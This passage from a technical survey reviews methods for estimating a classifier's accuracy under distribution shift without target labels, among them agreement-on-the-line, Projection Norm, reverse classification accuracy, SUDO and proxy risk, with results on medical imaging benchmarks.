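Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to learn such a correction from many models at once. The starting point was the finding of *Accuracy on the Line* that, on many benchmarks, a model's target accuracy is close to a linear function of its source accuracy. Fitting that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues noticed that agreement rates (one minus the disagreement rate) often fall on almost the same line:

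$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T(f)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)) + b,$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_T(f,g)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_S(f,g)) + b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relation closer to linear. The second line needs no target labels. One measures how often each pair of models agrees on source inputs and on target inputs, fits *a* and *b*, and puts *f*'s source accuracy into the first line.

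On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 95% source accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645. The line maps this to 1.192, which converts back to an estimated target accuracy of 88.3%, or an error of 11.7%. The line through the true accuracies, which had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, would have given an error of 12.6%.

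This version, ALine-S, uses *f*'s target predictions only through the fitted line. A second version, ALine-D, uses them directly. Subtracting the agreement equation for a pair from the average of the pair's two accuracy equations removes *b*:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T(f)) + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T(g))\right] = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_T(f,g)) + a\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)) + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(g))\right] - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_S(f,g))\right).$$

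Every term on the right-hand side can be measured or fitted. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models give three equations for their three unknown accuracies. With more models, the estimated accuracies are the ones that best fit all the equations.

The next table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The "plain agreement" column uses the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate, and the R squared column shows how well the agreement rates fit a line.

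| Target data | R squared | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected photographs) | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Tumour patches (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

On the satellite images, the correction cut the error of plain agreement from 9 points to 1.3 without training any model on target data. Methods that train on target data should therefore be compared with the corrected estimate as well as with raw seed disagreement. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D tracked accuracy slightly better than Projection Norm, a retraining method covered in the next section, but ALine-D used 29 additional models.

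A user can apply ALine-D to checkpoints saved during a single training run instead of training dozens of networks. When Baek and colleagues did this, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

The method did much worse on the wildlife and tumour images, where neither accuracies nor agreement rates fall on a line. A user can anticipate this failure because computing the R squared of the agreement rates requires no target labels. The hospital in the running example would learn that it should not trust the estimate, but it would still not know its model's error.

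### When the line is the wrong line

A high R squared shows that the agreement rates lie on a line, but the accuracies may not lie on the same one. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines had different slopes or intercepts for logistic regression, random forests and other classifiers that are not neural networks.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studied this theoretically for a simple two-layer network that predicts a number and in which only the second layer is trained. Whether the linear relation held depended on which sources of randomness the two models shared and on how many parameters they had. Even where the slopes matched, the intercepts could differ, which would make the estimates consistently too high or too low. Adding a standard penalty on large weights made the relation only approximate.

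The check cannot detect concept shift. If only the correct labels change, agreement stays the same, as does confidence. The agreement rates then lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise, and the method estimates no change in accuracy.

The wrong line is also a practical problem for foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adjusted to a task. Two runs start from the same weights, and the adjustment is often light, so they end close together. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared three ways of making the runs differ. They kept the image model CLIP fixed, trained only a final layer on top, and tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When the runs used different random starting weights for that layer, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 14.64% of the true accuracy.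 The average error was 37.01% when the runs used the data in a different order, and 35.85% when they used different random tenths of the data.

The agreement rates fell close to a line in all three cases. But when only the order or the choice of data varied, the models agreed too often on the target, and the line was too near the diagonal. A user who relied on R squared would have accepted the resulting error estimates. For the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch, the source of randomness made little difference.

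With random final layers and a mix of base models, the method worked well for language models. On questions about Reddit posts, ALine-D's estimate was off by 3.61% of the true score, compared with 26.56% for plain agreement and 19.06% for ATC. However, Saxena and colleagues excluded every shift with an R squared of 0.95 or lower from this comparison, including the tumour and wildlife images. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used without any adjustment to the task.

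*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out that researchers designed and validated disagreement estimates mainly for covariate shift on independent inputs. Inputs in a graph, such as linked web pages, depend on each other, and the paper suggests adjusting disagreement for how often neighbouring nodes share a class.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, for classifying white blood cells. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features using one dataset, then tested it on three others from different scanners and laboratories. All 15 scored at least 0.98 on the first dataset (on F1 averaged over classes), so source accuracy was little help in predicting which would do best elsewhere.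 The encoder chosen by source accuracy had an F1 0.235 lower than the best encoder's. The gap was only 0.051 for the encoder chosen by a simplified form of agreement-on-the-line, and the same for the encoder that agreed most with the others.

In that test, however, every cell type was equally common, and one rival method, which favours encoders whose predictions spread evenly over the classes, picked the best encoder every time. When Sharma and Tapadiva changed the mix to resemble real blood, where one cell type dominates, that method's cost rose to between 0.25 and 0.37. They did not run the agreement methods on the realistic mix but suspect that these may have the same weakness.

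## Retraining on the model's own labels for the target data

Networks trained on the same source data can share so many mistakes that their disagreement is a poor guide to their error. The simplest way to use the target data is to label them with *f* and train *g* on these pseudo-labels. This requires no labels from the new hospital and no special training method, but it creates a problem for any estimate based on disagreement.

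Suppose the tumour classifier *f* labels 10,000 patches from a new hospital, and *g* learns to reproduce all 10,000 labels. The disagreement rate is then zero, whether *f* was right every time or wrong on a third of the patches. In the identity from the second section, every error of *f* has become a case in which both models give the same wrong answer.

Testing *g* on target patches left out of its training, or stopping the training early, would produce some disagreement with *f*. But that disagreement measures how hard *f*'s labels are to imitate, which has little to do with whether they are right. For example, *g* could easily imitate a simple wrong rule, such as calling every pale patch healthy.

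Methods that train on *f*'s own labels therefore need evidence from somewhere else. Projection Norm compares the parameters of the networks. Reverse testing measures how well *g* does on labelled source data. (The next section covers methods that choose some pseudo-labels to differ from *f*'s.)

### How Projection Norm works

Most image and text classifiers start as a network, with parameters $\theta_0$, already trained on a large general dataset. Training this network further on the labelled source data, called fine-tuning, gives *f*. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) estimate *f*'s error on a target set in four steps.

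1. Label *m* target inputs with *f*.
2. Go back to $\theta_0$ and fine-tune it on these pseudo-labelled inputs. Call the result $\theta_g$.
3. Go back to $\theta_0$ again and fine-tune it on *m* labelled source inputs, with the same number of training steps and the same learning rate. Call the result $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two sets of parameters:

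$$\mathrm{ProjNorm} = \lVert \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \theta_g \rVert_2.$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all parameters, of which a ResNet18 has about 11 million. A larger distance predicts a larger target error.

The idea is that *g* can learn about *f* only from *f*'s labels on the target inputs. If the target resembles the source, those labels contain most of what *f* learned, and training on them gives roughly the same parameters as training on source data. If the two have little in common, *g*'s parameters end up further from *f*'s.

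The method uses a separate reference model because *f* may have trained on many more examples than *g*, which could move *f*'s parameters further from $\theta_0$ even without a shift. On CIFAR-10, however, using *f* itself as the reference worked as well or slightly better.

Projection Norm measures a distance. To convert it into an error rate, a user has to fit a line to several shifted datasets whose error rates are known, which requires labels. A hospital without such datasets can use Projection Norm only to compare target sets, for example to guess which of three new scanners causes the most mistakes.

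### Why parameters could contain what outputs do not

Yu and colleagues explain the method with a linear model that predicts a number. The source inputs are the *n* rows of a matrix *X*, and the number of input features is much larger than *n*. The correct answers are $X\theta_\star$ for some true parameter vector $\theta_\star$. Many parameter vectors fit the source data perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest, which is

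$$\theta_f = P\theta_\star.$$

Here *P* is the projection onto the space that the source inputs span. In other words, *f* has learned the part of the truth that the source data show, and its parameters are zero in every other direction. If the same $\theta_\star$ also gives the answers for the *m* target inputs $\tilde X$, the mean squared error on the target is

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\lVert \tilde X (I-P)\theta_\star \rVert_2^2.$$

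This error comes entirely from the part of $\theta_\star$ that the source data does not determine. The outputs of *f* on the target, $\tilde X P\theta_\star$, do not contain that part, so an estimate computed only from them, such as average confidence, cannot reflect this error.

In a simulation, Yu and colleagues drew source inputs that varied in 1,000 dimensions and target inputs that also varied in 500 new ones. The correct class depended on one old dimension and one new one. As the variation in the new dimensions grew, the classifier's error and the parameter distance both rose, but the average confidence stayed the same.

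Retraining on the pseudo-labels, again from zero, gives $\theta_g = \tilde P\theta_f$, where $\tilde P$ is the projection onto the space that the target inputs span. This model reproduces *f*'s output exactly on every target input, so the two never disagree there. Its parameters still differ from *f*'s, because it has lost whatever part of $\theta_f$ the target inputs do not involve. The linear version of Projection Norm measures the size of that loss:

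$$D = \lVert \theta_f - \tilde P\theta_f \rVert_2.$$

To connect the distance to the error, the theory makes three assumptions.

- **Covariate shift without noise.** One $\theta_\star$ gives the correct answers on both source and target.
- **Equal norms.** The source data and the target data show equally large parts of the truth: $\lVert P\theta_\star\rVert_2 = \lVert\tilde P\theta_\star\rVert_2$.
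- **Shared main directions.** The *k* directions in which the source inputs vary most span the same space as the *k* directions in which the target inputs vary most. The remaining source directions are orthogonal to the remaining target directions. (Yu and colleagues state a slightly weaker condition for the remaining directions, but their proof uses orthogonality.)

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of $\tilde X^\top \tilde X$, which measure how much the target inputs vary in each direction. Then

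$$\frac{\lambda_m}{m} \le \frac{L}{D^2} \le \frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{m}.$$

The proof starts from the third assumption, under which the error comes only from the directions that belong to the target alone. The error equals the squared length of the truth in those directions, with each direction weighted by its eigenvalue divided by *m*. The squared distance $D^2$ is the squared length of the truth in the directions that belong to the source alone. These are different parts of the truth, and only the equal-norms assumption relates their sizes. It makes the source and target totals equal, and the shared directions contribute the same amount to each total, so the two remaining parts must also be equal.

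### A case with two parameters

A two-dimensional case shows how much depends on that assumption. Let all source inputs lie along (1, 0), and let the truth be $\theta_\star = (1, b)$. The source data determine only the first coordinate of $\theta_\star$, so $\theta_f = (1, 0)$. Let the single target input be the unit vector $\tilde x = (\cos a, \sin a)$, at an angle *a* to the source direction.

The original model predicts cos *a*, and the correct answer is cos *a* + *b* sin *a*. The squared error is therefore $b^2\sin^2 a$.

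The refitted model is $\theta_g = \cos a\,(\cos a, \sin a)$. Its prediction for the target input is also cos *a*, so it agrees with *f*. Its squared distance from $\theta_f$ is

$$(1-\cos^2 a)^2 + \cos^2 a \sin^2 a = \sin^2 a.$$

| Angle *a* | Squared distance | Squared error, *b* = 0 | Squared error, *b* = 1 | Squared error, *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
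| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The distance equals the error when *b* is 1, at any angle. For other values of *b* it can be far too high or far too low, because neither the source labels nor the target inputs depend on *b*, so the distance can't either. The theory avoids this problem by assuming orthogonality and equal norms. In this example, the orthogonality condition makes the angle 90°, and equal norms then require *b* to be 1 or −1. The impossibility results in the second section show why an assumption of this kind is needed.

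The table also shows that the distance can be useful when *b* is unknown, if *b* is the same for every target set. The error is then a fixed multiple of the squared distance, so the distance ranks the target sets correctly, and a few labelled sets are enough to find the multiple. But a realistic problem has many new directions, each with its own *b*, and different shifts may involve different directions. A multiple learned from blurred images may therefore not apply to images from a new scanner.

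Yu and colleagues checked the assumptions using a linear approximation of a ResNet18, in which each image's features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at $\theta_0$. With 5,000 source images from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 corrupted ones, the two norms were within a factor of two of each other for most kinds of corruption. This comparison requires target labels. The 200 main directions of the two sets lined up well, and later ones were closer to orthogonal. The linear distance correlated with the error of the real, fine-tuned network, with an R squared of 0.914, compared with 0.962 for the full method.

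This is good support for a trend but weaker support for the size of an error estimate, since a factor of two in a norm becomes a factor of four in its square. The eigenvalues also fell off roughly as a power law, so the bound's upper and lower limits can be far apart.

### Results on corrupted images and on text

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 18 kinds of artificial corruption, such as snow, pixelation and motion blur, each at five strengths. Yu and colleagues also tested MNLI, a text dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The target data for MNLI came from other datasets for the same task, with changes such as swapped words or misleading word overlap. The next table gives R squared, averaged over three networks for images and two for text.

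| Data | Projection Norm | ATC | Average confidence | Seed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.939 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| MNLI | 0.603 | 0.522 | 0.505 | 0.409 |

Projection Norm has the highest average in each row, but its lead over ATC on CIFAR-10 is small, and ATC did better on VGG11, one of the three networks there (0.931 against 0.891). No method did well on text, where an R squared of 0.603 leaves about 40% of the variation in error unexplained.

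Projection Norm's advantage came mostly from the hardest target sets. All the methods did well when the error was below 40%. Above that, average confidence and ATC often underestimated the error, while Projection Norm stayed accurate even at errors of 90%. The linear theory would suggest this result, because a large error in that theory means that the target depends heavily on things absent from the source data.

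Projection Norm's errors also differ from those of the other methods. Yu and colleagues fitted a line for each method on CIFAR-100 and compared the residuals. The residuals of any two other methods had a correlation of at least 0.65, and those of average confidence and ATC had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between Projection Norm's residuals and any other method's was between −0.19 and 0.05. Even so, averaging Projection Norm with ATC raised R squared only from 0.978 to 0.982, because it was already close to 1.

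The method works less well when there are few target images for fine-tuning. R squared stayed at 0.94 or higher with 1,000 images. With 500 it was 0.946 on CIFAR-10 and 0.903 on CIFAR-100, and with 100 it fell to 0.784 and 0.466. A clinic that wants to check a classifier on its first 100 X-rays would therefore get little from the method. A pathology department can cut thousands of patches from a few slides, although these may not represent all its patients. The number of training steps mattered less, and 200 worked about as well as 1,000.

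Yu and colleagues replaced the pseudo-labels with the correct labels for the target images to learn what role the pseudo-labels play. R squared on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.972–0.982 to 0.813–0.870, depending on the network, and they conclude that pseudo-labelling is essential to the method. The linear theory does not predict this drop. In the two-dimensional case, fitting the correct answer instead of *f*'s gives a squared distance of $(1+b^2)\sin^2 a$, which does depend on *b* and so contains more information about the error. The linear model therefore leaves out whatever makes pseudo-labels better in real networks.

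### Where the distance misleads

Projection Norm responds to any difference between source and target, including differences that make the task easier. Yu and colleagues tested this with label shift. They sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by how often the network got them wrong and split the uncorrupted test images into five sets of 20 classes, from the hardest to the easiest. A network fine-tuned on only 20 classes ends up far from one fine-tuned on all 100, so Projection Norm typically predicted too much error, and it did worse than the existing methods. A hospital that sees an unusual mix of diagnoses could get a false alarm for the same reason.

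Adversarial examples produce the opposite mistake. These are images with small changes computed to make a network misclassify them. Yu and colleagues made one from every CIFAR-10 test image, varied the maximum change allowed per pixel, and converted each method's score to an error rate using a line fitted on the corrupted images.

| Largest change | True error | Projection Norm | ATC | Average confidence |
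|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31.4% | 7.2% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% | 17.4% |
| 1.0 | 96.0% | 31.8% | 1.3% | −0.3% |
| 2.0 | 99.9% | 26.4% | −2.2% | −6.2% |
| 8.0 | 100.0% | 28.1% | −2.4% | −6.5% |

For the strongest attack, Projection Norm predicted an error of 28.1%, but the network was wrong on every image. The other two estimates were below zero, because the attack makes the network extremely confident in its wrong answers. Yu and colleagues count this as a success relative to the alternatives. The prediction does work as a warning signal, but it is too far off to be useful as an error estimate. For the weakest attack, Projection Norm gave the worst estimate of the three methods.

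Projection Norm has also done badly on ordinary changes of setting, which are less extreme than adversarial attacks. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) proposes a rival method and tests Projection Norm on more datasets. Two of them, Office-31 and Office-Home, contain pictures of everyday objects from different sources, such as product photographs, webcam images and clip art. The values are again R squared, averaged over three networks.

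| Target data | Projection Norm | ATC | Average confidence | Seed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.927 |
| Office-31 | 0.162 | 0.593 | 0.493 | 0.006 |
| Office-Home | 0.135 | 0.480 | 0.768 | 0.071 |
| Tumour patches (Camelyon17) | 0.737 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.982 |

The result on corrupted images held up, but on the Office datasets the distance was almost unrelated to the error. The tumour figures are weak evidence about any method, because Camelyon17 has only five hospitals and a line easily fits so few points. They also concern a different task from the rankings in the first section, which compared many classifiers at one hospital.

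The exact figures may understate how well the older method works, because researchers who propose a competitor have little incentive to tune it. But the pattern fits the two-dimensional case. Artificial corruptions damage the same test images to different degrees, so a single multiple may relate distance to error for all of them. Clip art and webcam images differ from product photographs in different ways, so there is no reason to expect one multiple to fit both.

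The rival method, GdScore, skips most of the retraining. It labels the target data with *f*, but uses a random label wherever *f*'s confidence is 0.5 or lower, on the assumption that most of *f*'s mistakes are there. It then computes the gradient for the network's last layer, which measures how strongly training on these labels would change that layer. GdScore ran up to 80% faster than Projection Norm, and its R squared was 0.608 on Office-31 and 0.837 on Office-Home.

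The random labels affect how well GdScore predicts error. On Office-31, with one of the networks, R squared was 0.495 when GdScore kept all of *f*'s labels, 0.667 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.114 with a threshold of 0.8. A user without target labels cannot tell which threshold suits a new shift. The method also depends on *f* being less confident where it is wrong, as do the confidence estimates in the first section.

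### Testing in reverse

One can also train *g* on the target data with *f*'s pseudo-labels and measure its error on the labelled source data, instead of comparing parameters. This error should be low if the pseudo-labels are mostly right, because *g* should then have learned the task, and high if they are bad. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, trace the idea to earlier work on reverse testing and reverse validation, which used it to choose the best of several models.

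This method has a version of the zero-disagreement problem. Suppose the tumour classifier labels every dark patch as tumour. This rule has an error of 3% at the source hospitals and 33% at a new hospital, where a different stain also darkens healthy tissue. If *g* learns the rule exactly from the pseudo-labels, its error on the source data is also 3%, so the reverse test would give the pseudo-labels a good score even though 33% of them are wrong.

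In the two-dimensional case, the refitted model predicts $\cos^2 a$ for the source input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1. Its squared error is $\sin^4 a$, which grows with the angle but again does not depend on *b*.

A reverse test can therefore detect a mistake only if *g* learns something from it that fails on the source. It will miss systematic mistakes on kinds of input that the source does not contain. It can also miss scattered mistakes if *g* is trained on enough correct labels to average them out.

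### Reverse classification accuracy in medical images

The idea has had most use in segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or a lesion by labelling every pixel of a scan. The usual measure of quality is the Dice score. If *A* is the model's region and *B* is the expert's, it is

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A doctor needs to know whether the outline for a particular patient is usable, so an average over all patients is not enough.

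Valindria and colleagues adapted the reverse test to single images and called it reverse classification accuracy. They train a second segmentation model on one new scan alone, using the outline that *f* produced as the label. They then apply the second model to a set of reference scans that experts have outlined, and use its highest Dice score on any of them as the estimate for the new scan. They use the highest score because a model trained on one scan will fail on patients who look very different, even if the outline was good.

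The test used whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers, with 15 organs and bones in each, for 525 structures in total. Three models served as *f*, and three served as the second model. The simplest second model, a single atlas, involves no learning in the usual sense. It deforms the new scan to match a reference scan and carries the outline along. The ranges in the table are over the three versions of *f*.

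| Second model | Correlation with true Dice | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Single atlas | 0.955–0.973 | 0.051–0.067 |
| Random forest | 0.828–0.881 | 0.120–0.168 |
| Small neural network | 0.721–0.773 | 0.209–0.252 |

An average error of 0.05 to 0.07 is good enough to separate usable outlines from poor ones. With the single atlas, the method correctly sorted 81% to 89% of structures into good, medium and bad. The neural network did worst because one scan contains too little data to train it, particularly for small organs. Part of the highest correlation, 0.973, is trivial because the true and estimated scores are both zero when *f* finds no organ. Without these cases, the correlation falls to 0.892.

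Valindria and colleagues deliberately weakened one of the segmentation models to test whether the method detects failures. The single atlas detected most of the bad outlines, but not those of the bladder. The bladder is so bright in one type of MRI image that the second model could apparently learn what it looks like from a bad outline and then outline it well in a reference scan. This is the averaging-out problem, because the second model was better than its training labels and its score was therefore a poor measure of their quality.

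The estimates also worked only for some measures of quality. In a test with the random forest, the correlation was 0.881 for the Dice score, which measures overlap, but 0.022 for the average distance between the two outlines' surfaces. A surgeon or radiotherapist may care more about that distance than about overlap.

More importantly for distribution shift, all the scans came from one study of healthy people. The experiment shows that reverse testing can find individual failures among similar scans, but not whether it can do so when the new scans come from a different hospital or from patients with a disease that the reference set lacks.

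*ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to ten medical imaging datasets and replaced the atlas with general segmentation models that can copy a task from an example without further training. Such a model takes the new image with *f*'s outline as its example, then outlines the eight reference images most similar to the new one in the same way. An estimate took 0.70 seconds with one of these models and 0.37 seconds with the other, about 85 and 162 times faster than the atlas, which took about a minute. The atlas failed completely on microscope images of cells, which have no fixed shape or position, so deforming one image to match another makes little sense. On those images, the slower of the two models reached a correlation of about 0.76.

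Cosarinsky and colleagues also replaced the single estimate with a range that should contain the true Dice score 90% of the time. They start with the range between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the scores on the reference images, which is lopsided because reverse classification accuracy tends to underestimate quality. They then widen it by a fixed amount, chosen so that the range contains about 90% of the true scores on a further set of images with expert outlines.

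The 90% guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which are used to set the width of the range, so it may not hold when the scanner or the patients change. In the experiments, the share of true scores inside the range varied from 82.0% to 96.1% across datasets and second models. Cosarinsky and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to differences between the calibration and test images, and they reached 90% in controlled experiments without such differences.

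### SUDO: trying both labels

In reverse testing, *g* is trained on *f*'s labels, so it may also learn *f*'s rule. *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids this by giving the target data every possible label in turn. The method, SUDO (short for pseudo-label discrepancy), uses *f* only to sort the inputs. With two classes, it works as follows.

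1. Run *f* on the target data and group the inputs by the probability it gives for the positive class, for example into ten intervals.
2. Take a sample of target inputs from one interval and label all of them negative. Add an equal number of labelled positive inputs from the source.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two groups and measure its performance on held-out source data. Call the result $s_0$.
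4. Label the same target inputs positive, add labelled negative inputs from the source, train another classifier and measure its performance in the same way. Call the result $s_1$.
5. Compute the difference, $s_0 - s_1$.

The usual performance measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for perfect ordering and 0.5 for guessing.

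Suppose nearly all the patches in an interval are tumour. Labelling them positive gives a sensible training set, and $s_1$ might be 0.9. Labelling them negative gives a training set with tumours in both classes, and $s_0$ might be 0.5. The difference $s_0 - s_1$ is −0.4, which suggests that the interval is mostly tumour. If the interval is half tumour and half healthy, both labellings are equally bad and the difference is near zero. Kiyasseh and colleagues treat predictions in such an interval as unreliable and recommend sending them to a human expert.

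The paper tests SUDO on 656 skin images with two classifiers whose AUCs fell from 0.88 and 0.92 on their own data to 0.56 and 0.67 on these images. Across ten intervals, the absolute correlation between the SUDO value and the true share of malignant cases was 0.76 for the better classifier. For the other, the paper gives 0.84 in one place and 0.94 in another. On tumour patches from the unfamiliar hospital in Camelyon17, the correlation was 0.79. That test covered only predicted probabilities between 0.10 and 0.75, so it left out the most confident predictions of tumour, where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

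SUDO has an advantage over confidence estimates when a model is overconfident. Kiyasseh and colleagues trained a classifier of product reviews for too long, which made its probabilities extreme, and SUDO still tracked its performance. An overconfident model can rank inputs usefully even if its probabilities are wrong.

The most interesting test used data without labels. A small neural network used counts of common word pairs in cancer patients' notes to predict whether their general health was good or poor, which doctors often fail to record. Kiyasseh and colleagues then compared survival among the patients whose predictions SUDO marked as reliable. Median survival was 1.87 years for those predicted to be in good health and 0.68 years for those predicted to be in poor health. Among patients whose doctors had recorded their health, the figures were 2.07 and 0.95 years. Survival also depends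 on other things, but few evaluations in this field include an outside check like this.

These correlations do not rule out one weakness in the design. In every training set, one class comes entirely from the target data and the other entirely from the source. If the two hospitals' images look different, the classifier can separate the classes by hospital without learning anything about tumours. It would then do badly on the source data under both labellings, and SUDO would report the interval as mixed when it may not be. A stronger shift makes this shortcut easier. Kiyasseh and colleagues found in simulated data that large changes in how each class is distributed can make SUDO uninformative.

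SUDO also estimates which class dominates an interval, which is not the same as *f*'s error. To compare whole models, Kiyasseh and colleagues average the absolute SUDO values over the most extreme intervals, repeat this as they add intervals closer to the middle, and compute the area under the resulting curve. This score ranked the two skin classifiers correctly, but a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time. Because the score uses absolute values, a classifier that gave every tumour a low probability and every healthy patch a high one would score as well as a perfect classifier.

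The method also depends on good source labels. When Kiyasseh and colleagues flipped half of the held-out labels in a simulation, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33. This is an extreme case, because flipping half the labels at random leaves them with no information. It doesn't show how much ordinary labelling mistakes would hurt.

### Ranking six chest X-ray models

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) used the SUDO curve to rank six image models by how well they would detect pneumonia in PadChest, a set of 88,018 chest X-rays. None of the models had been trained on PadChest. Five were built for medical images, and the sixth, CLIP, was a general model. The labelled source data came from MIMIC-CXR (37,457 images), NIH ChestX-ray14 (4,770) and CheXpert (563).

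Each model turns an image into a list of features. In one version of the test, a small classifier trained on source labels predicted pneumonia from these features. In the zero-shot version, the model compared each image with written descriptions of pneumonia and of its absence, without any training for the task. Larrea and colleagues computed the SUDO curve for each model and compared the resulting ranking with the true one. They also tested the obvious alternative, ranking the models by their AUC on held-out source data. The table gives rank correlations with the true order, using ten intervals.

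| Source data | SUDO, trained classifier | Source AUC, trained classifier | SUDO, zero-shot | Source AUC, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| NIH | 0.943 | 0.829 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| CheXpert | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.886 |

With six models, a rank correlation of 0.943 means that exactly one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, so SUDO was very close to the true ranking in all three cases with a trained classifier. But source AUC was about as good, since each method was better in one case and they tied in the third. In the zero-shot version, source AUC was better in two of the three cases. On these results, a hospital with plenty of labelled source data has little reason to use SUDO, which is more complicated.

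SUDO did better than source AUC when labelled evaluation data were scarce. With only 100 held-out images from NIH, its average rank correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUC. With 50 images from CheXpert, the figures were 0.880 and 0.706. With 50 from MIMIC-CXR, they were 0.683 and 0.605, so neither ranking was very reliable. An AUC computed from 50 images is noisy, and SUDO can also draw on thousands of unlabelled target images.

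The study covers one disease and one target dataset, and its three tests are not independent because they share the same six models. Larrea and colleagues also adjusted the target sample to contain the same share of pneumonia cases as the source, which requires target labels. They describe this adjustment as an experimental control that the method does not need, but all the rankings use it. In the blood-cell comparison by Sharma and Tapadiva, a change in class frequencies was enough to make the best selection method perform poorly.

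The test with few labels was also limited, because Larrea and colleagues reduced only the images used for evaluation. They kept the full set, about 30,000 labelled X-rays for MIMIC-CXR, for training the classifiers and for the labelled half of each SUDO comparison. The study did not test the case of a hospital with only 50 labelled images in total, which would have to use them for training as well.

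## Retraining with domain adaptation and self-training ensembles

A second model trained only on *f*'s labels for the target data tends to reproduce *f*'s mistakes. The other way to avoid this is to make the second model more accurate than *f* on the target data. It then disagrees with *f* mainly where *f* is wrong, so the disagreement rate is close to *f*'s error. Domain adaptation can produce such a model without using *f*'s predictions.

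Adaptation often falls short, though, and nobody can measure by how much without target labels. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle a second model that is weaker than desired.

### Proxy risk: searching a set of check models

The check models of Chuang and colleagues have two parts. An encoder turns an input into a list of features, and a predictor turns the features into a class. Training a check model *g* means minimising

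$$J(g) = \mathrm{err}_S(g) + \alpha\, d(g),$$

where *d* measures how much the distribution of the features differs between source and target, and α sets its weight. A further network estimates *d*, as the first section described. A model with a low *J* is right on the source and uses features that look the same on the target. For the tumour classifier, these might be the shapes of cells instead of the shade of the stain.

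Many different models can reach a low *J*, and they may disagree with each other on the target. Chuang and colleagues therefore take the whole set of models with $J(g) \le \varepsilon$ and define proxy risk as the largest disagreement between *f* and any of them:

$$\mathrm{proxy}(f) = \max_{g:\,J(g)\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{dis}_T(f,g).$$

Because the proxy risk is a maximum over the set of check models, the triangle inequality implies that the true error of *f* can exceed it by at most the target error of the *best* model in the set. One good check model is therefore enough to keep the estimate from being much too low. The proxy risk can also exceed the true error, by up to the target error of the *worst* model. A larger ε makes it more likely that the set contains a good model, but it also admits models that disagree with *f* because of their own errors.

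The search has three steps.

1. Train a check model to minimise *J*.
2. Continue training it to maximise $\mathrm{dis}_T(f,g) - \lambda J(g)$, where λ sets the penalty for letting *J* rise.
3. Check on validation data that *J* is still at most ε, and take the largest disagreement among the models that pass.

When Chen and colleagues re-ran the method with the original settings, they used λ = 50 and let *J* rise by 5% or 10% above its value after the first step. Gradient descent cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, so the second step maximises the distance between the two models' class probabilities. (Other substitutes can find more disagreement, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows for the critics in the next section.)

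### Why a more powerful encoder can be worse

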